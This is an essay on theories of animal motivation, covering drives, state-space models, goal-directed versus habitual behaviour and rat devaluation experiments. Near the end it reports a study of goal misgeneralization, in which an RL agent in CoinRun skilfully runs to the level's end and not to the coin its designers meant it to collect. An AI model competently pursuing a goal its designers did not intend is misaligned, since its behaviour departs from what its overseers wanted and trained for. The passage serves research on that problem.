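Neal Miller's best-known argument for drives, from 1959, was that they reduce the number of links a psychologist needs to explain behavior. A rat can be made thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. Miller's three measures of thirst were drinking, bar-pressing and tolerance of quinine. Relating every condition directly to every measure takes nine links, but putting "thirst" in the middle reduces this to six, three from the conditions to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

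The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions and measures. Linking ten conditions directly to ten measures takes 100 links, but linking them through a single variable takes only 20. Ashby and Bamber describe such a variable as a bottleneck between what the experimenter changes and what the experimenter measures.

But the six links are enough only if each condition affects every measure through thirst alone. Each exception needs a direct link of its own, so one exception makes seven links, and three make nine, at which point nothing is saved. The brain injection that makes rats drink needs such a link, because for a time the injected rats tolerated less quinine than water-deprived rats that were equally thirsty, judged by the volume they drank. "Thirst" can still be a useful summary, but it leaves out this difference.

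### Wiepkema's three factors

Wiepkema studied the bitterling, a small freshwater fish that lays its eggs in living mussels. The male defends a mussel against rivals and leads females to it. Wiepkema recorded how often each of about a dozen behaviors came before or after each of the others, then used factor analysis to explain the associations. Three factors accounted for most of the variation. Wiepkema called them aggressive, sexual and nonreproductive.

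The finding that a few factors could summarize many behaviors supports something like a drive. It gives less support to a single drive to reproduce, since fighting off rivals and courting females both help the male reproduce but belong mainly to different factors. The factors could also reflect something outside the fish. For example, chasing and butting may occur close together in time because a rival is nearby.

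Factor analysis can also overlook reversals, because it usually works from correlations. Titz shows this with about 618,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire meant to measure five broad traits, with 24 questions for each. If one variable explained all the answers about a trait, people who scored higher on one question should never score lower, on average, on another. Titz made 2,760 such comparisons and found 267 statistically significant reversals.

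One of the questions about conscientiousness was whether people put little time and effort into their work. People who strongly agreed were more conscientious, according to their other answers, than people who merely agreed, perhaps because some of them read the question in an unexpected way. Yet the question had done well in a factor analysis, with a loading (a measure of how closely a question follows a factor) of .65 on a factor for striving to achieve. These were comparisons between people, not experiments, and they don't show that Wiepkema's factors were wrong, but they show why a researcher who finds a factor still has to test whether one variable is enough.

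### Turning on hunger in a mouse

The strongest recent evidence for something like a hunger drive comes from AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. In 2011, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson activated these neurons with light in well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes. Krashes and colleagues activated them with a drug the same year, and the mice also worked for food. Betley and colleagues later found that mice learned to avoid places and flavors paired with activation of the neurons, as though the activation felt unpleasant.

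Eating and working therefore moved together, unlike in Miller's operated rats. There is also some discriminant evidence, because activating different neurons, in the subfornical organ, makes mice drink water. If ethologists had known of these neurons in the 1950s, the idea of a hunger drive might have seemed much more respectable.

AgRP neurons still do not act as the single variable D. When a hungry mouse finds food, their activity drops within seconds, before it has eaten much, if anything, yet it goes on to eat. If hunger were only their activity at each moment, the mouse would lose interest as it reached the food. In 2015, Denis and colleagues found that mice without these neurons still ate rich, tasty food. The neurons can start a lot of feeding, but other causes can also make a mouse eat.

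### One electrode and several behaviors

In 1968 Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski showed that the effects of an electrode could change, although older experiments with electric current had also seemed to switch on hunger. They took rats that regularly ate, drank or gnawed wood when current passed through an electrode in the hypothalamus, removed the food, water or wood each rat had been using, and continued the stimulation intermittently. Many rats began one of the other two behaviors instead. A rat that had eaten might now drink, with the electrode in the same place and the current unchanged. When the experimenters returned the food, the rat would often do both.

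If the current had simply made the rat hungry, the rat should have searched for food when its food was taken away, and it is hard to see why it would drink instead. Valenstein's group thought the stimulation did not produce a specific drive like hunger or thirst. It seemed to make the rat ready to do something, with the objects around it and its recent experience helping to determine what. This is closer to Hull's general drive than to Lorenz's separate energies, though gnawing, eating and drinking are only a small part of what a rat can do.

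Kent Berridge and Valenstein later tested whether such stimulation made food more pleasant. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and they gape at bitter tastes. Ordinary hunger usually increases the signs of pleasure at sweet tastes. The stimulation made the rats eat more, but it did not increase those signs and may have increased the signs of dislike. The rats seemed to want the food more without liking it more.

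*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. Dopamine-related brain systems produce this pull, which can occur without a conscious desire. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. The two usually occur together but can occur separately. In one experiment Berridge describes, people addicted to cocaine worked for doses too small to produce any feeling they could report, and chose them over salt water.

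The pull of a drink also depends on more than how much water the body lacks. Other researchers showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to consciously see. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces, although their reported mood did not change. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. To predict how much someone would drink, you would therefore need to know both how thirsty they were and which face they had been shown.

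### What is left of hunger

Going without food makes a rat eat more, work harder and put up with more bitterness. That is good evidence of a common cause, and a more accurate model would keep it while giving each measure other causes as well:

mᵢ = fᵢ(D, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for everything else that affects a particular measure, such as how full the stomach is or how hard the bar is to press. Some of these causes may affect several measures at once. If the causes hardly change, the measures will rise and fall together and D will predict them well. But a brain operation, a drug or an unusually tasty food can change the causes a lot, and an observer who has only seen rats under ordinary fasting cannot know how badly the prediction will then fail.

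The word "hungry" can still be useful for suggesting what to test. Dhein defends the word "instinct" in this way in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*. Critics had complained that when scientists found one supposed mark of instinct in a behavior, such as being common to the whole species, they took the other marks for granted. Dhein agrees that one mark does not guarantee the others but thinks it can be a good reason to look for them. Similarly, someone who sees a rat overeat can guess that it will also work hard for food, and then test the guess. The guess would have been wrong for Miller's operated rats.

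## What did the state-space approach put in place of drives?

If hunger alone doesn't predict what an animal will do, one remedy is to add more variables. In 1975 David McFarland, an ethologist at Oxford, and Richard Sibly did this systematically in *The Behavioural Final Common Path*. They dropped the assumption that each group of behaviors has its own inner quantity, and described an animal by everything that currently affects what it does next. McFarland and Houston's book *Quantitative ethology* (1981) developed the idea under the name "state-space approach".

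### An animal as a moving point

A causal factor is any condition, inside the animal or outside it, that affects what the animal does next. For a dove, causal factors include how much food and water it lacks and how much grain it can see. The state space has one axis for each factor, so the dove's condition at any moment is a single point. With two factors the space is an ordinary graph, and with ten it can't be drawn, but each point is still a list of numbers, one for each factor.

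McFarland and Sibly called the activities that compete for control of the animal "candidates". At each point in the space, every candidate has a tendency, a number that expresses how strongly it competes, and the animal performs the candidate with the highest tendency. The theory assumes that observers can sort behavior into activities that cannot occur at the same time, and that the causal factors fully determine which activity occurs. The paper's title comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used "final common path" for the nerve cells through which every reflex must act to move a given muscle.

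A motivational isocline joins the points at which one candidate has the same tendency, as a contour line on a map joins places of the same height. A boundary runs wherever the two strongest candidates have equal tendencies. The dove eats on one side of the boundary and drinks on the other.

Whatever the dove does also moves the point. Eating dry grain lowers its food deficit but raises its water deficit, so the point drifts toward the region where the dove drinks instead of eating. In Lorenz's theory, performing an act used up the energy for that act, whereas in the state-space approach each activity can change the conditions for all the others.

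### A dove that is hungry and thirsty

Suppose a dove's feeding tendency is its food deficit multiplied by the strength of the food cue, which is higher when more grain is in view. The numbers here are invented. A dove that lacks 8 grams of food and sees a cue of strength 2 has a feeding tendency of 16. So does a dove that lacks 16 grams and sees a cue of strength 1, and one that lacks 4 grams and sees a cue of strength 4. These three points lie on the same isocline, which is a hyperbola because a smaller deficit can always be offset by a proportionally stronger cue.

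In this example, drinking works the same way, with a water cue of 2, and each gram of grain adds half a milliliter to the water deficit. The dove starts 8 grams short of food and 6 milliliters short of water.

| Grain eaten (grams) | Food deficit (grams) | Water deficit (milliliters) | Feeding tendency | Drinking tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 |

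The dove reaches the boundary after eating 1⅓ grams, when it lacks 6⅔ grams of food and 6⅔ milliliters of water. It then turns to the water, although it is still quite hungry.

The boundary depends on the cues as well:

water deficit = food deficit × (food cue / water cue)

On a graph of the two deficits, this is a straight line through the origin. If the experimenter doubles the food cue to 4 by adding grain, the line becomes steeper, which enlarges the region in which the dove eats. Starting from the same deficits, the dove now eats 4 grams before it drinks.

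This scheme can account for measures that disagree, as when the thirsty dove works for food but leaves it uneaten. Suppose a dove's willingness to work for food depends only on its food deficit, while its willingness to swallow dry grain depends on its food deficit minus its water deficit. A dove that lacks 5 units of food and 1 of water scores 5 for working and 4 for eating. A dove that lacks 8 units of food and 7 of water scores 8 for working and 1 for eating, so it works harder than the first dove but eats less.

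The single drive becomes a special case that an experimenter can test. If one hunger drive controlled both working and eating, any two states with the same level of that drive would produce the same amount of work and the same amount of eating, so the isoclines for the two measures would coincide. In the example they don't, because water affects one measure and not the other.

### Why the dove does not dither

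A dove that always performed the strongest candidate would keep switching between feeding and drinking at the boundary, because one sip would make feeding the stronger candidate and one grain would make drinking stronger again.

Sometimes this would be the best thing to do. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, scored a simulated animal by squaring its two deficits and adding the results. An animal with deficits of 4 and 3 scores 25, and lower is better. Taking one unit off the larger deficit lowers the score to 18, while taking one off the smaller lowers it only to 20. The animal therefore does best to work on the larger deficit until the two are equal and then keep them equal, as long as switching takes no time. If the food and the water are far apart, the animal wastes time on every trip between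 them.

There were already two proposals for what keeps an animal at one activity. In a model that Ludlow published in 1976, the current activity inhibits all the others until one of them becomes strong enough to break through. Houston and Sumida (1985) used positive feedback, in which performing an activity strengthens the motivation for it for a while. Marshall and colleagues added inhibition between the motivations to Houston and Sumida's model. If x₁ is the food deficit, v₁ the motivation to eat and v₂ the motivation to drink, then

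rate of change of v₁ = c₁ × (rate of change of x₁) + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

and the equation for drinking is the same with the numbers exchanged. In one of their simulations c₁ was −1. Eating makes x₁ fall, so its rate of change is negative, and multiplying by −1 gives a boost to the motivation to eat. The second term makes a larger deficit raise the motivation, and a negative c₃ makes the motivation decay. A negative c₄ lets the motivation to drink suppress the motivation to eat.

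They ran the model with many values of these constants, distances between food and water, and rates of interruption. The best results always came when inhibition was stronger than decay. Under those conditions, a small lead for one motivation grows because it suppresses its rival, which then inhibits it less. The animal therefore stays longer at each dish. Settings in this region came within 3 percent of the best score found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged a little over 12 percent. The benefit is modest and was found in a simulated animal, but experiments on several species do show that animals make longer visits and switch less often when sources of nutrients are farther apart.

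In this model, two doves with identical deficits can behave differently if one has just been eating and the other has just been drinking. The animal's state now includes its motivations as well as its deficits. Houston and Sumida found it hard to tell Ludlow's model from the one with positive feedback by behavior alone, because the two produce such similar patterns.

Some switches may not need any change in the deficits at all. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, pictured the animal's motivation as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Let ρ be the ball's position, with eating at 0 and drinking at 1, and let a be the strength of hunger and b the strength of thirst. The height of the ground is

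V(ρ) = ρ²(1 − ρ)² + aρ² + b(1 − ρ)²

With no hunger or thirst, the valleys are equally deep. Thirst raises the ground at the eating end by b and leaves the drinking end where it was. If a is 0, the valley for eating disappears once b reaches 1/8, and the ball rolls to drinking. But random jolts can carry it across the ridge earlier. The animal then shows what ethologists call time-sharing: it alternates between eating and drinking in bouts of a fairly steady average length, even while its needs stay much the same.

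In simulations, thirstier animals started drinking sooner and drank for longer. When a simulated robot had to leave a comfortably warm place to reach food in the cold, it set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to go all the way. There is also slight evidence of such valleys in nervous systems. *Dynamics of Mode-Switching in Neural Networks* describes an artificial network trained to reproduce the main features of recorded neural activity. The network settled into one of two stable regions, corresponding to seeking food and seeking water. But these regions were found in the artificial network, which could match the recordings without working the same way as the nervous system.

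### Courting guppies and choosing doves

To draw an isocline for a real animal, an experimenter has to know the animal's internal condition before it acts. This is unusually easy with male guppies because the markings on their skin show that condition. Baerends, Brouwer and Waterbolk used these markings in a 1955 study, twenty years before McFarland and Sibly's paper, as Baerends (1976) recounts in *The Significance of Colour Patterns in Fish*.

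A courting male follows a female, gets in front of her, and bends his body into an S, a display called the sigmoid. If she follows him, he tries to copulate. Black markings on his body appear and fade during courtship. For example, a round patch near the tail appears early and later gives way to a rectangular patch on the side. The researchers counted how often each common pattern accompanied an incomplete sigmoid, a full sigmoid and a copulation attempt, and used these counts to rank the patterns by the strength of the male's tendency to mate.

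The external factor was the size of the female, since males respond more strongly to larger females. The researchers waited until a male courting a less than ideal female showed a particular pattern of markings, then suddenly presented him with another female in a glass tube. They varied her size to see which combinations of markings and size led him to posture in front of her, begin a sigmoid, or complete one. A male whose markings indicated a weak tendency would still give the full display if the female was large, while a smaller female was enough for a male with a strong tendency. The lines joining combinations that produced the same display, called isoclines, looked like hyperbolas.

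This is good evidence that internal and external factors can make up for each other. It is weaker evidence about what the internal factor is, because the researchers had scaled the markings using the same kind of behavior they wanted to explain. Baerends also saw signs that more than one tendency was involved. Males often bite during the early phase, and the jump that ends it looks like a ritualized escape. The scale of markings might therefore combine a rising tendency to mate with falling tendencies to attack and flee.

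In doves, which have no such markings, an experimenter can use one tendency to measure another. If a dove lacks both food and water, its choice between them shows which tendency is stronger. If a large food deficit with a weak incentive, such as grain that arrives slowly, balances the same thirst as a smaller deficit with a stronger incentive, the two combinations lie on one feeding isocline. Sibly used this logic in 1975 to study deficit and incentive in doves, and ethologists generally took the results to favor the view that feeding tendency is deficit multiplied by incentive.

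In 1976 Sibly and McCleery published a method based on this boundary. An experimenter who controls how much a dove eats and drinks can follow its path across the graph of food and water deficits and mark where its preference changes. Marks from many paths trace the boundary. The experimenter can then tell from a single choice which side of the boundary a dove is on, even if its exact deficits are unknown. The method needs care, because a dove that tends to stay with its current activity will cross the boundary before it switches. The boundary will then seem to be in a different place depending on whether the dove has been eating or drinking.

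### Do deficit and cue add or multiply?

Baerends warned against concluding from the hyperbolas that the guppy multiplies its internal state by the size of the female. The shape of the curve depends on how the researcher measures and plots the variables, a problem that Houston and McFarland had analyzed in 1976.

The dove's isocline shows why. It contained the deficits 16, 8 and 4, paired with cues of 1, 2 and 4, and each pair multiplied to 16. If both factors are measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which goes up by one each time the old number doubles, the deficits become 4, 3 and 2, and the cues become 0, 1 and 2. Each pair now adds to 4, so the hyperbola becomes a straight line, although nothing about the dove has changed. A guppy's markings have no natural unit, so a researcher who spaced the patterns differently along the axis would bend that isocline too.

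Measuring deficits in physical units helps somewhat, because the experimenter can't stretch a scale of grams at will. If the food deficit in grams is multiplied by the cue, raising the food cue rotates the boundary around the origin. If the two are added, the whole boundary shifts sideways and keeps its slope. These rules predict different choices. If the food cue is 4, the water cue is 2, and a dove lacks 1 gram of food and 2.5 milliliters of water, multiplying gives 4 for food and 5 for water, so the dove drinks. Adding gives 5 and 4.5, so it eats. With the same cues, a dove that lacks 6 grams and 10 milliliters eats under the multiplying rule and drinks under the adding rule.

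A rotated boundary would show that the deficit, measured in grams, combines with the cue by multiplication. But the dove's nervous system need not register the deficit in grams. If it registers something closer to the logarithm of the deficit, it could produce exactly the same choices by adding.

A researcher may have no trusted units and know only which combinations of deficit and cue produce more feeding than others. Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement, published in 1964, gives conditions under which this ordering can be enough to determine the scales. One condition is that changing one factor must not reverse the effect of the other, so if a larger deficit means more feeding with one cue, it never means less with another. Another applies to any three deficits a, b and c and any three cues p, q and r. If a with q produces at least as much feeding as b with p, and b with r at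 least as much as c with q, then a with r must produce at least as much as c with p. The factors must also vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in the other.

When such conditions hold, deficit and cue can be measured on scales that add, and the researcher can choose only the scales' zero points and a common unit. Otherwise, the animal's choices may fit many different scales, or may show that no additive scales exist. Even when the conditions hold, the researcher could exponentiate the scales and describe the same choices by multiplication.

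A factor of zero is an exception. If feeding depends strictly on hunger multiplied by the strength of the food cue, a dove with no cue will never try to eat, however hungry it is. If the two factors add, enough hunger will make up for the missing cue. Lorenz's starling went through the motions of catching and swallowing prey that was not there, which is a problem for a strict product unless Lorenz missed some speck that served as a weak cue.

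Changing the scale of the graph doesn't change which combinations produce the same response. For example, a male guppy with one marking gives the same display to a large female as a male with another marking gives to a small one. But how much more motivated one male appears than another depends partly on the scale chosen.

### Inferring states from sequences

In experiments like these, the experimenter must be able to set the animal's deficits, but often researchers have only a record of what the animal did. In 1995 MacDonald and Raubenheimer modeled such records with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state changes from moment to moment and affects what the observer sees. They interpreted the hidden states as motivational states.

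A simple version has two states, hungry and thirsty. Suppose that a hungry animal feeds in 70 percent of observations, drinks in 10 percent and grooms in 20 percent, while a thirsty one drinks in 70 percent, feeds in 10 percent and grooms in 20 percent. Between one observation and the next, the animal has a 90 percent chance of staying in the same state. The observer sees it feed twice, drink once, and feed twice more. It may have been hungry throughout, or it may have become thirsty for one observation and then hungry again. The first history is about 12 times as probable, because it avoids two unlikely changes of state. If the animal had drunk three times in a row, a spell of thirst would be about four times as probable as hunger throughout.

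In a hidden Markov model, an act need not be a direct sign of what the animal is motivated to do. A hungry animal may groom, walk about or drink while still hungry, and a spell of hunger can differ greatly in length from a bout of feeding. A computer estimates the probabilities from the record of behavior. The researcher decides how many states to allow and what to call them, so "hungry" is the researcher's interpretation of a state in which feeding is common.

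The standard model also omits a central part of McFarland and Sibly's scheme: behavior changes the state. Feeding makes an animal less hungry, but in the example, the chance of leaving the hungry state is 10 percent at every step, whether the animal has eaten one grain or a hundred. To include satiation, the model would have to make that chance depend on what the animal has eaten. This would bring it closer to McFarland and Sibly's scheme, in which the state is a point moving through a space of deficits.

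### Too many axes, and perhaps one currency

The greatest practical difficulty is the number of measurements. Testing five levels each of two causal factors requires 25 combinations. Six factors would require 15,625, which would take more than 42 years at one combination a day. Each test also changes the state it measures, because a dove that eats during the test no longer has the deficit it started with. Unsurprisingly, the best-known experiments used two factors at a time.

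A more basic objection is that a state space with enough axes can fit any behavior. McFarland and Sibly argued that isoclines could represent *any* model of the reversible processes behind an animal's behavior, but then no behavior could show that the framework was wrong. If two doves with the same deficits behave differently, the researcher can add an axis for what they were doing beforehand, and then another for the time of day, much as early ethologists could invent a new drive for each new behavior. The approach makes predictions only once a researcher commits to particular axes and isocline shapes, for example by multiplying deficit by cue strength.

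This may be why some ethologists kept grouping causal factors into larger systems, which others had called drives or instincts. In *The Motivational Basis of Fish Behaviour*, Colgan treated the existence of such systems as a question for experiment, but he thought they were a likely solution to the problems fish commonly face and very convenient for research. A few groupings are easier to work with than dozens of separate axes, so long as someone has checked that the factors in each group act together.

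The final comparison between candidates requires a common scale. In the dove's case, a food deficit of 8 grams beat a water deficit of 6 milliliters when the cues were equal. This assumed that one gram of food counts as much as one milliliter of water. If feeding, drinking, sleeping and fleeing all compete in this way, each needs a score on the same scale, and the theory, which rejected single drives, seems to end with a single quantity that governs everything the animal does. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues make this step explicit by expressing all needs in a "common currency". Their model compares each internal variable with its desired level, converts the difference to a common range, and gives extra weight to dangerous extremes.

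A common currency would not restore the unitary drive. A drive was supposed to explain why an animal's feeding behaviors rise and fall together. Under a common currency they need not, because working for food and swallowing it can have separate scores that depend on different factors.

There is a good argument that animals would benefit from such a currency. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) points out that actions have many kinds of benefits and drawbacks. A trip to a waterhole provides water, but it takes time and energy and may bring the animal close to a predator. An animal that can represent the expected value of each option can weigh these against each other, and will often use its abilities more efficiently as a result. Spurrett uses "preferences" to mean the internal states that represent these values, not just behavior that looks as though it maximizes something.

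According to Spurrett, no animal puts a consistent value on every option it can distinguish, although the argument by itself implies that animals should. Producing and processing such values uses resources, and natural selection can only work with the designs available. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods but switch between foraging and other activities by a mechanism that involves no preferences.

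An animal can also choose between two activities without representing their value. In Marshall's model, two motivations suppress each other until one prevails. An observer could calculate from the animal's choices how much water is worth a gram of food, but the animal itself might not represent that exchange rate. The rate might not apply to other choices either. If a fish flees from every predator however hungry it is, no amount of food will balance the danger, and a rate calculated from its meals would not help predict when it will flee.

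## Can behavior reach a goal without being guided by it?

In McFarland and Sibly's model, a hungry and thirsty dove ends up fed and watered without aiming for this. It only performs whichever activity has the higher tendency at that moment, and no part of it represents the condition it ends up in. McFarland later distinguished three ways a system can reach a goal, which the blog post *Goal attaining systems* (2011) summarizes from his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*.

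| Kind of system | How it reaches the goal | Animal example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-achieving | It registers that it has arrived, but nothing steers it there | A bird shifts about on its nest until the eggs feel right | A robot vacuum wanders at random until it touches its charging dock |
| Goal-seeking | It tends toward the goal without registering it at all | Woodlice slow down in damp air, so they collect in damp places | A self-righting lifeboat rolls upright after a wave |
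| Goal-directed | A representation of the goal guides what it does | A person plans a route | A thermostat compares the room with its temperature setting |

The thermostat and the human planner are the post's own examples. The thermostat's setting is a physical part of the device, and the heating depends on the difference between that setting and the room's temperature. A system can therefore be goal-directed in this sense and still be very simple. The woodlice have no such setting, although someone who saw only where they gathered might think they were looking for damp.

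In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau treats it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest is not. In McFarland's terms, the pendulum is goal-seeking. The woodpecker is harder to classify because its hunting, like the *Portia* spider's, might follow a simple rule.

### The 1989 debate

McFarland argued about this with two philosophers and a physiologist in seminars at Oxford in the 1980s. In the resulting book, *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989), he questioned whether the scientific study of animals needs the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behavior.

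McFarland starts from the fact that animals continually trade off the drawbacks and benefits of what they do. Suppose a gull is flying to a rubbish dump where it can get 10 units of energy. (The numbers are invented.) The flight uses 1 unit a minute and has four minutes left, so going on is worth 6. Flying to a nearby beach instead is worth 3. Then a headwind doubles the time left to eight minutes, so the dump is worth only 2, and the gull turns toward the beach.

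A system that worked only to reduce its distance from the dump would have kept flying. The gull's behavior depends on a comparison that changes from minute to minute, and the gull could make this comparison without representing either destination as a goal. For example, it might turn aside whenever flapping becomes hard and food is in view. An observer who left before the wind rose would have said the gull's goal was the dump, and one who arrived later would have said it was the beach.

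This shows that such behavior doesn't require a represented goal, but not that the gull lacks one. A gull could also behave this way by picturing the dump and the beach, estimating what each is worth, and choosing between them. It would then be both trading off costs and benefits and acting on represented outcomes, as people do when they give up on a distant restaurant because of traffic.

McFarland denied that even human behavior is goal-directed. On his view, natural selection has programmed people to believe that their goals guide them. Okasha suggests that McFarland rejected mental representation altogether because it seemed impossible to reconcile talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. That is a much bigger claim than the one about trade-offs, and the gull example gives it little support. A shopper who writes a list and then buys what is on it seems to be guided by a representation,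 however neurons produce the behavior.

Alan Montefiore, one of the philosophers, replied that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without concepts such as intention, so we have to accept their importance in human behavior. When we understand a remark like "the dump is closed", we normally take the speaker to be trying to tell us something. This is a strong argument for using such concepts to explain human behavior, but it doesn't show that we need them to explain the gull's.

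The physiologist Denis Noble agreed with McFarland that intentions do not cause neural events, but held that intentions are still responsible for our actions. Noble recounts the background, a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Charles Taylor, in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022). Taylor imagined matching a series of behaviors with the neural events that accompany them. The behaviors might show an explanatory pattern even if the neural events looked disordered. For example, a gull might abandon the dump because of wind on one day and because of rival gulls on another. Its brain activity could differ greatly between the two days, yet "it goes where food is easiest to get" would explain both departures. Noble concluded that whether such explanations are valid is a conceptual question that experiments cannot settle.

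The other philosopher in the seminars, Kathy Wilkes, mostly sided with McFarland. She argued that when we say that someone has an intention, we are not usually claiming that a physical state corresponds to it. She also found it hard to think of real cases in which an account that used intentions and one that did not were competing explanations of exactly the same thing.

Predicting what a gull will do in a situation nobody has observed takes more than a pattern in its past behavior, even if Noble and Wilkes are both right about everyday explanation. A gull that compares destinations and a gull that turns aside when flapping gets hard will behave alike in a headwind. They may behave differently when a tailwind makes the dump easy to reach but an injured wing makes flapping hard.

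### A robot that cleans without aiming at a clean house

McFarland and Thomas Bösser applied the same idea to machines in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993). They judged intelligent behavior by its outcome, not by the mechanism that produces it. Their main example was a household robot that washes dishes, puts them away, cleans floors and windows, and recharges its own battery.

A conventional design would give the robot the goal of a clean house and have it work out how to achieve it. McFarland and Bösser instead gave it simple skills and a way of deciding which to use. The house gets clean because the robot keeps reassessing the costs and benefits of each activity, based on things like the number of dirty plates, and switches when another activity becomes more worthwhile.

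The roboticist Benedict St Johnston reviewed McFarland and Bösser's book in *Tin men in pinnies* (Times Higher Education, 1995) and objected that the design left out the hard parts. Robots of the time could not tell plates from other objects, let alone dirty plates from clean ones, and they easily got lost on the way back to a charger. Combining the values of even four activities into one function was complicated. McFarland and Bösser accepted that only a few activities could compete at once, but did not explain how the robot would rule out the rest. They also gave no example of a real robot to support the theory.

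The design still illustrates well how a goal can belong to the designer and not to the machine. Lanz and McFarland, in *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), pointed out that goals look different to an agent, its designer and a naive observer. The designer of the household robot wants a clean house, and an observer would probably say the robot wants one too. But if someone hid the dirty plates in a cupboard, the robot would register fewer dirty plates and move on to the floors.

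Scott Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. Its goal seems to be to reduce the amount of blue. But it shoots at a blue hologram and ignores the projector, and if someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander argues that the robot is not minimizing anything. Calling its goal "to minimize blue, except in the case of holograms" would only change the description to fit the robot's mistakes.

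### Devaluing the outcome

In a comparable experiment on real animals, Adams and Dickinson tested in 1981 whether rats keep working for food they have come to dislike. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. With the lever out of reach, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. They then returned the lever but disconnected it, so that pressing produced no food.

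Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the pellets they used to work for than if they had learned to dislike the free pellets. Illness itself cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats must have learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad, and then combined the two.

Why disconnect the lever? Compare two imaginary rats. The first works out the value of pressing from what it expects to get:

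value of pressing = chance that pressing produces food × current value of the food

If pressing always produced food worth 10, pressing was worth 10. When illness lowers the food's value to −5, pressing is immediately worth −5, and the rat has no reason to press. The second rat has only a stored value for pressing, V, which changes only when it presses and something follows:

new V = V + 0.1 × (reward − V)

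After training, V is 10. Illness does not change it, because the rat was not pressing the lever when it became ill. On the disconnected lever, each press earns 0, so V falls to 9 and then to 8.1, whether or not the rat now dislikes the pellets. If the lever still delivered pellets, V would drop to 8.5 after one press for a rat that dislikes them, but stay at 10 for a rat that still likes them. The rat that dislikes them would soon seem to have acted on the food's new value, although it had only learned from further presses.

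By Dickinson's test, the first rat's pressing is goal-directed and the second's is a habit. Both rats press the lever and get food throughout training, and it may be impossible to tell them apart from a record of that training.

Practice can turn goal-guided behavior into habit. In 1982 Adams reported that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned it for 100 presses, but not in rats that had earned it for 500. This suggests that the food has less to do with the behavior of the more practiced rats, even though they may look more determined to get it. They may still represent the food well. The result shows only that its current value no longer governs their pressing.

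How rewards are scheduled matters as well as the amount of practice. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats that earned food by number of lever presses with rats for which food became available only after a period of time. After similar amounts of training, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Habits are harder to produce in people than in rats. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation.

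A related test, called contingency degradation, leaves the food as good as ever but makes the action pointless. Let the contingency be

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat has a 5 percent chance of food in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The difference, ΔP, is then .05. If the experimenter also gives food in 5 percent of the seconds when the rat does not press, ΔP falls to 0, although each press is followed by food as often as before. Hammond showed in 1980 that rats press less when free rewards remove this difference. Free food might reduce pressing by keeping a rat busy eating, so later experimenters trained rats on two actions that earned different foods. When they gave one of the foods for free, the rats cut back more on the action that had earned that food than on the other action.

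Okasha thinks Dickinson is too strict in requiring an action to pass this second test, because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which actions cause which rewards. Such learning matters for reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that", which is a more demanding ability. Each test is still useful on its own for predicting behavior. The first indicates whether an animal will stop when the outcome becomes worthless, and the second whether it will stop when acting no longer changes its chance of getting the outcome.

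### The coin at the end of the level

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agent learned by trial and error on many automatically generated levels. The coin was at the far right in all of them, so the agent's behavior fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the far right.

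When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game but used it to reach a place with no reward. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend.

The training could not have prevented this. Whenever the agent reached the coin it also reached the end, and whenever it failed to reach one it failed to reach the other. For every possible trajectory τ in the training levels,

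points for reaching the coin in τ = points for reaching the end in τ

A learning program would therefore make exactly the same adjustments whether it received the first set of points or the second. The goal the agent appears to have afterward depends on what is easy for the network to learn. Running right works in every level and does not require recognizing a coin.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent collected the coin much more reliably if they moved it in a few percent of the training levels. Suppose they move it in 2 percent of levels, and an agent that always heads for the end bumps into the coin by accident in half of those. At 10 points per coin, the agent loses an average of 10 × .02 × .5 = .1 points per level, or 1 percent of the points available. If the coin is never moved, the agent loses nothing by heading for the end, so training doesn't push it to change.

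Moving the coin is good evidence that the agent wasn't trying to reach the coin. It is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level. The agent may have just learned to run right, which would make it more like a rat with a habit than one working for a particular food. To separate these possibilities, someone could start the agent in the middle of a level that ends on the left. Mathematical proofs have also addressed the general problem that many goals fit the same behavior.

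### Does training give a system goals?

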